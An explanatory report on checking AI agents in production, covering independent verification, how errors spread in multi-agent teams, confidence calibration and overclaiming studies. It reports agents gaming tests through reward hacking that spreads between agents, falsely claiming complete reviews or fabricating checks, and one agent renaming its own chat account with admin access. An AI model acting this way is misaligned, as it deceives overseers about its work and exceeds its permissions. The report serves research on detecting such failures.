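# Independent Evaluation and Verification of AI Agents in Production

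## What independent checking of AI agents means

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents, alone or in teams, to answer customers, change software, draft court filings and handle bank and patient records. Independent checking means testing that work against evidence the agents did not supply, before the work takes effect and while the system runs. Much of the vocabulary comes from spacecraft and defence engineering, where customers often pay one group to write a program and another to look for its mistakes.

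### A refund by four agents

Suppose an online shop uses four agents to handle complaints. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The first agent reads the message and picks out the order number and the problem. The second looks up the order and the returns policy and decides how much to refund. The third issues the refund through a payment tool, and the fourth writes to the customer. Agents that divide a task and pass results to one another form a multi-agent system. The shop runs this system in production, meaning in live use, so a mistake can pay out real money.

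A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies context, runs the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat an agent as the model and the harness together. Either part can cause a failure. For example, the second agent may refund too much because the model misread the policy or because the harness supplied last year's version.

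A trajectory is the full record of one run. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on, up to the final state, where x is the relevant state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the result the agent observes. They compare it with a task specification that has four parts: an outcome that must hold at the end, invariants that must hold where they apply, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. For the lamp, the outcome is that the customer has $60 back and a message confirming it. One invariant is that the shop never refunds the same order twice. A run that reaches the outcome completes the task, but it complies with policy only if every action was authorised and the invariants held. An agent that paid the right sum through a manager's login would complete the task but violate policy. A run can also end safely without a refund if the specification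 allows the agent to stop or to pass the case to a person.

Even a complete trajectory may not establish what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A travel-booking agent may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The database record and the shop's payment ledger are examples of ground truth, which is evidence that does not come from the agent.

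### Four ways to check the same team

Before launch, the shop can evaluate the agents on old or invented complaints with no money at stake. Anthropic gives the example of testing a support agent that must refund a frustrated customer. Code checks the database to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks the tool calls to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. A second language model, called an LLM judge, assesses the tone, the clarity of the explanation and whether the reply was based on the policy the agent had fetched. Each test needs several runs because the same agent can succeed on one and fail on the next. If it succeeds on 75% of attempts, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

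The shop needs verification at run time, a test of each output before it takes effect, because a success rate does not show whether the refund now waiting in the queue is right. A rule between the second and third agents might compare the proposed amount with the price in the order database and hold the payment if they differ. Each test, rule, model or person that makes such a check is a verifier, and the verifiers together make up the checking layer.

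Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a proposal for building verification into agents, attach four conditions to the word:

- The verdict comes from a component distinct from the one that did the work.
- The verdict binds, so the agent cannot treat it as advice.
- Each verifier inspects one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the trouble began.
- Retries are finite, and when they run out the system declines and names the level that failed.

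A second call to the same model can meet the first condition if it receives only a restricted input, but an agent that rereads and approves its own decision in the same conversation does not meet it.

Monitoring covers the running system as a whole. If refunds rose from 3% of orders to 9% in a week, someone should ask why, even if every payment complied with its rule. Anthropic acknowledges that with this method, problems reach users before the company learns of them, the signals are noisy, and there is often no ground truth to grade against.

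An audit is a systematic examination of the system and its records by someone not responsible for running it, sometimes an outside firm. The auditor might compare 200 of last quarter's refunds with the ledger and the policy, and check whether the amount rule was switched on for the whole quarter. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it covers the checks as well as the agents. It depends on records. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of machine-learning engineering practices, recommends logging every check, pass or fail, with the input, the output, the model version and the time.

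### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. The 2004 edition of standard 1012 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2005) describes verification as objective evidence that software conforms to its requirements, and validation as evidence that it solves the right problem and satisfies its users' needs. The IEEE has since issued a newer edition (IEEE, 2025).

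Suppose the shop's specification requires the agents to refund the price of a broken item. The customer paid $60 for the lamp and $8 for delivery, and the agents refund $60. That refund passes verification. If the shop meant to refund delivery for broken items as well, the specification is wrong, and checking the agents against it won't reveal the error.

People use the terms "verification" and "validation" more loosely than the textbook suggests. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), a procedure for checking mission software, gives two definitions of validation, and the first (does the system satisfy its specified requirements?) sounds much like verification. The procedure also lists three plainer questions: will the software do what it is supposed to do, will it avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and will it respond as expected under adverse conditions? Test writers easily forget the third.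 For example, they may not test whether an agent resends a payment request that timed out and so pays the customer twice.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) apply the distinction to agents that write software and find four gaps between what people want and what runs in production. The requirement gap is between what people want and the written specification, and the conformance gap is between the specification and the program. The evaluation gap is between the specification and the few tests the agent can see, since an agent can pass those tests without meeting the specification. The model gap is between the assumed environment and the actual one. They argue that verification closes only the conformance gap. Withholding the checker's tests from the agent addresses the evaluation gap, and the other two need human approval and evidence from live use.

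### Three kinds of independence

Safety-critical projects also restrict who can do the checking. IEEE defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) as work done by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent of the development organization".

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or test the shared ones first, because a faulty tool can hide the same mistake from both groups. Under managerial independence a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence puts the checking budget in other hands, so that the developers cannot spend it when a deadline looms. IEEE grades five common arrangements:

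| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the project's lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
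| Embedded | The developer's staff, within the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form of independent checking, independent verification and validation (IV&V), is for software whose failure could kill people or end a mission. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook entry, requires IV&V for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their life, among others. Real organisations are often independent in some ways but not in others. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office that reported to the director of the Johnson Space Center and not to the Shuttle programme, but drew part of its checking funds from that programme.

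Separation also slows feedback. The US Air Force told the same committee that findings took longer to come back the further checkers were from daily development. It considered the delay worthwhile because IV&V had found errors that everyone else would have missed. NASA also reports that fresh reviewers found problems in Shuttle and space station software well into operations. Both accounts are testimony from organisations that run such programmes, and neither compares the results with projects that had no IV&V.

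Sion and April apply the three kinds of independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may use a different model. For managerial independence, the builder's own control loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, which means nobody should reward the verifier for the builder's success. At the shop, a verifier loses technical independence if it reads the second agent's justification before judging the amount, managerial independence if that agent can skip it, and independence of incentive if the shop tunes it to close more tickets. SE-ML goes further and rules out any shared code, model weights or runtime dependencies, though even separately built checkers can make the same mistakes.

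### Faults, errors, failures and two rates

Wang and colleagues take three more terms from the study of dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of the service specification. Suppose the first agent reads order 4417 as 4471. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong number in the case record is the error. If the third agent then pays out $240 for a stranger's armchair, that is a failure. A verifier that compares the name on the order with the name on the complaint can catch the error before the payment and prevent the failure. A failure can also occur when the final result looks fine. If the agents reveal another customer's address while issuing a correct refund, that is a safety failure.

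Two numbers describe how well a verifier does this job. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a verifier that flags everything detects every mistake. Here are invented figures for 1,000 proposed refunds:

| | Wrong refunds (40) | Correct refunds (960) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 30 caught | 48 false alarms |
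| Verifier passes | 10 missed | 912 paid without delay |

The verifier catches 30 of the 40 wrong refunds, a detection rate of 75%, and flags 48 of the 960 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. This means 48 of its 78 flags, about 62%, delay a refund the customer was owed. If a better model cut the wrong refunds to 8 in 1,000 and the verifier's rates stayed the same, the verifier would catch 6 wrong refunds and hold about 50 correct ones.

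### Whether agents need a separate check

One view is that no model can verify its own work, and SE-ML states this almost as strongly. Afoud and Wu attribute the problem to the usual design, in which one model picks the strategy, takes each action and judges whether the result is good enough, so nothing outside that loop can reject it. An engineer at Anthropic who had agents build whole web applications found that they confidently praised their own work even when a person would call it mediocre.

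Sion and April tested this view experimentally. An agent wrote programs and tests for them, and then the same model, in a fresh conversation, wrote further tests from the specification and the code. The later tests caught an average of 95% of the 46 faults they had planted, compared with 85% for the agent's own tests. The agent had handled certain subtle interactions correctly but never tested them, so a later change could have broken them unnoticed. However, the two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults.

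The opposing view is that better models, ordinary tests and human review are already enough, and that an extra layer adds cost and new faults. The same experiment also supports this view. All 15 of the builder's final programs were correct, so a release gate had nothing to stop, yet under the strictest reading of the independent tests it blocked 14 of them. Six of those blocks came from a bug in the software that ran the tests, which was discovered when the builder rejected the complaints. Without the bug, the gate still blocked 8 programs.

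Cost also matters. The Anthropic engineer's system, with a separate planner and evaluator, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, although the single agent's game did not work. On a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" for tasks the model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability. *AllPath* (2026), an account of a live trading agent, lends support to human review. The coded gates rejected nothing, and the operator found the most instructive incidents by hand after they had passed every gate. A gate that never rejects anything may be doing nothing, or the agent may have learned to stay within its limits.

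This disagreement is partly about what counts as a verifier. A human reviewer is one, and so is a test that someone other than the agent wrote. It is harder to decide how much checking to add to these for a given task. That depends on how often the agents err, which errors the existing checks already catch, and how much harm a missed error or a false alarm does. Sion and April could not measure how many bad releases their gate would stop, because no bad program ever reached it. Ordinary tests are also less reassuring than they were, now that coding agents often write the tests themselves.

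## How errors enter and spread in multi-agent systems

A system's error rate depends partly on the length of its tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects mistakes. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 82% of the time, a 50-step run about 61%, and a 69-step run just under half.

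In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a given level s. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the limit is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. An accuracy gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore matter a great deal in production.

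### Why the formula misleads

Multiplying agents' success rates can underestimate how often the whole team succeeds, because agents tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each of four refund agents handles 90% of complaints correctly. If their errors are independent, all four get a complaint right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But if all four fail on the same confusing 10% of complaints, the team still succeeds on 90%.

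*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind when it tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login or fixing a rejected request. Multiplying the success rates on the single tasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task runs would pass, but 74.4% did. These figures exclude two groups of chains that contained most of the chains no model passed. Part of the gap arose because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so an agent could fail at another intermediate step and still pass.

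Runs also last longer when agents can repair their errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and an existing error has a 5% chance of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agents never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60% survive. Real agents repair some of their errors but miss many.

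The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns. The more wrong totals a model saw, the worse it did on turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

But reasoning does not make p constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two open reasoning models on the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short task may do worse on those same steps in a long one.

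Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a run. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of equivalent human work, then concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls. Zhao shows that plotting success against task length cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Learning how errors behave therefore requires reading the runs themselves. *The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

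### The agent that renamed itself

Wang and colleagues did this with a structured record for each failed run. The annotator looks for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, then records how the error spread and where it became visible. Other fields show whether anything in the trajectory contradicted the error, whether anyone flagged it, how the system responded, and which controls could have caught it.

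One example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. A single agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server.

The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner, so the directory listed two Alex Turners. It guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, none of which worked. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex", followed by its question. It then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

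The fault was the decision to change the directory, and the lasting error was the belief that Turner had received the question. The agent could see the duplicate name in the directory and the name at the top of the conversation, but used neither. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule against changing the directory, a check that the message is going to the right person, and a limit on identical waiting turns. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have left the account renamed.

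### Ninety-five failed runs

The main study covers 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and seven come from another public collection, MAD. Who&When contains runs of Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and of CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents assigned expert roles.

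In the Who&When runs, faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, or about the ninth step of a 50-step run. The failure typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision that the agent made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup result or a check it had never performed. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

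From there an error usually spread through normal collaboration, when one agent sent a wrong belief to another, which acted on it. In 10 of the CaptainAgent runs, the error began when the manager gave its team of experts a garbled or substituted version of the task, so they worked on the wrong question. A verifier cannot catch this by comparing their answer with the manager's version, so it needs the user's original request.

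The agents could often have noticed the error before the run failed. In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory already contained evidence that contradicted it. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 runs it reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

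An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response removed the error completely. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but not the belief behind the mistake, so the same loop returned in another form. Wang and colleagues studied failed runs and traced the fault that led to each failure, so an error the agents had fully repaired would rarely have qualified. The finding therefore doesn't show how often repairs work.

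They also judged which controls would have detected each error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Runs within reach | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
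| A recorded source for each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. These counts are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

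A separate instance of Claude annotated each trajectory, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking how far human annotators would agree. They did compare Claude's answers with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. Where they differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

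Both collections date from 2025, so the runs come from models well behind current ones, and the exact percentages may not carry over. But in *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) hand-annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents built on seven frontier models. They also found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

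### Failures outside the agents

Sometimes the harness introduces the error. While reading the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a request from the orchestrator, the orchestrator crash, and the harness print a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A text search of the whole collection, which did not rely on Claude's annotations, found the crash in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs (45%). In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness supplied an answer.

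The collection's human annotators attributed 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, mostly the web browser. The blamed agent may well have made an earlier error, but fixing it would not stop the harness from returning a made-up answer after a crash. The same could happen at the online shop if the payment agent crashed and the harness sent the customer a stock message saying the refund was on its way. Evaluators should count such runs separately from agent errors.

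Messages between agents can also fail in transit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately dropped, delayed, altered or truncated messages in more than 15,000 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because that evidence never arrived.

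The success rate depended heavily on how the agents were connected. A team that passed work along a single chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs with faults, and a team organised under a supervisor succeeded in 3.2%. A third layout kept the chain but also sent the worker's evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision, and it succeeded in 53.0%. Zhou and colleagues left that second route undamaged, so the result shows the value of an intact copy of the evidence. The second route would not help if the worker's evidence were wrong to begin with, since both routes would carry the same mistake.

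An agent that receives a wrong message may correct it, pass it on or make it worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these responses one agent at a time and used them to predict how errors would spread through the system. Across conditions, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. They tested only models from the Qwen family. If the method works with other models, a company could use it before launch to find the handoffs that most need a check.

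### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

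Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

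When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% among gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

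Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

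Vaid offers two compatible explanations for the spread. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents how to cheat, because even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the faulty test. If agents cheat partly because they see this code, a verifier that blocks bad work should also keep it away from other agents. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

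Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting a new conversation between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

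Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the shared record had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings made almost no difference when an honest agent put them in the shared record, above its own code, instead of in chat.

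These experiments put agents under unusual pressure because no honest program could pass every test. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating can also start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others reported the cheating to the group, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it.

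## Why an agent's own confidence and reports are not enough

Some agents in Vaid's experiments reported the faulty test, so an agent's own account can be useful. A company that relies on such accounts needs to know how often they are accurate.

At the online shop, the second agent could vouch for a refund in several ways. It could state its confidence, such as a 90% chance that the amount is correct, but that confidence can be too high. It could claim that it read the returns policy and looked up the order, but it may not have done that work. It could also report the result of its own test, such as a short script that recomputed the amount and got the same figure, but a test can pass a wrong answer.

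### Measuring stated confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. Of all the refunds it rates at 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts cases into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases n in each bin out of N in total:

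ECE = Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose the second agent decides 100 refunds. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 right (70%). It reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

Now suppose the agent gives every refund a confidence of 62%, its overall success rate. Its ECE is zero because 62 of the 100 refunds are right. But the confidence is useless for deciding which refunds to check, since it is the same for all of them.

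To pick out bad cases, an agent must give its right answers higher ratings than its wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applies all three measures to whole agent runs. For the 100 refunds they come out as follows:

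| Ratings | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as the agent stated | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.254 |
| 62% for every refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| 90% changed to 70%, and 60% to 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.226 |

The constant guess beats the agent's own ratings on both ECE and the Brier score, although it can't distinguish successes from failures. A company with records of past outcomes can rescale the agent's ratings to match the real success rates, as the last row shows. This fixes the calibration but doesn't change the order of the ratings, so the AUROC stays the same.

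Badly calibrated confidence can therefore still be useful. If the shop has time to check only 40 refunds, it should choose the 40 that the agent rated at 60%. It would find 20 of the 38 wrong refunds, compared with about 15 if it chose at random.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. For each of three models, one run wrote the change, and separate runs of the same model estimated the chance that it would work. Some estimators saw only the task and the existing code. Others reviewed the finished change, with either an ordinary prompt or one that told them to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

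| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was well above the actual success rate. Estimates made after ordinary review also distinguished poorly between good and bad changes, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work scored slightly higher for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), even though they were based on less information.

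Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it was unsure of a setting's exact name. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer gave 82%, but the change failed. With only 100 tasks, however, the difference between early and late estimates is not statistically significant for any of the models.

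The bug-finding prompt cut overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would drop the new field from its output, and the change failed. If a company accepted every change rated at 70% or more, ordinary review would let through 72% of the failing changes and bug-finding review 45%. Bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

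For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on working and failing changes (11 and 12 points), so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling the ordinary estimates improved calibration far more, giving an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt. But since the AUROC was only 0.58, the rescaled estimates were probably little more useful than a constant guess of 35%. With Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more on failing changes, as it should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

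Asking for estimates during the work did not solve the problem. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that went on to succeed.

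The study covers only coding and tests older models. The estimates also always came from a separate conversation from the one that wrote the code, so the results do not show what an agent would predict about work it did earlier in the same conversation. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were also overconfident about each other's changes, so a preference for one's own work does not fully explain the problem.

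### Confidence over a long run

An agent can be calibrated on every step and still badly misjudge how likely the whole run is to succeed. As with the team of refund agents, that likelihood depends on whether errors fall in the same runs. If an agent takes ten steps and correctly gives each a 90% chance of being right, the share of runs that succeed could be 90% if all the errors fall in the same runs, about 35% if they are independent, or zero if every run contains exactly one.

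Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this argument formally and recommend measuring calibration at checkpoints during the run. When they did this for four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs, so a single calibration figure for a long task can be falsely reassuring.

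Confidence also depends on the tools an agent uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model that answered from memory with versions that could search for information or run code. On factual questions that every version got wrong, training the model to use search raised its average confidence from 88% to 95% in one set and from 86% to 97% in another. On maths problems, training it to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 89%.

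Their explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, which the model takes as support for its answer, whereas a program crash clearly signals trouble. Likewise, finding a returns policy may make the shop's second agent surer of its refund, even if the policy is last year's. The comparison used a model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those most companies deploy, and even 89% is very high confidence in a wrong answer.

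A single confidence figure also mixes different kinds of doubt. Suppose a customer has ordered two lamps and complains about "my lamp". The agent should take care if it is unsure how to apply the policy, but ask if it is unsure which lamp the customer means. Matsnev had agents give one number for confidence in the next action and another for uncertainty about the request, and ask for clarification when the second number was high. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a necessary detail, using two numbers improved F1 by 73% over a single confidence figure, averaged over five models. F1 combines the share of unclear requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed.

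### Claims about work done

A claim such as "I read every file" is easier to check than a probability, because the agent's trajectory can show whether it is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to measure overclaiming, which means reporting work that the trajectory shows the agent did not do. The definition does not require judging whether the agent meant to deceive.

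Their test, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and state how it scoped the review. Its five tasks range from a security audit of 100 code files to a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection fits within the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. All the tools work, and nothing in the prompt encourages the agent to lie.

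The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. An LLM judge compared the brief with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had disclosed that it hadn't opened them. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap:

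| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review, falsely | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| An incomplete review | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often, and those that admitted the gap missed even more, so the false claim itself does not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A false claim does harm after the review, because it leaves the reader with no reason to look again.

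All the models had this problem, but it took different forms. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs. In its own incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review.

An agent can also open a file without reading all of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Even an agent that has read the evidence may not notice what is wrong with it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. In those runs, the model also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. It may have been recalling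 the familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

A further 1,200 runs tested whether dividing the work would help. Six models did the same reviews, either alone or with instructions to use subagents, which are additional agents that each take part of the task. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Misleading reviews fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

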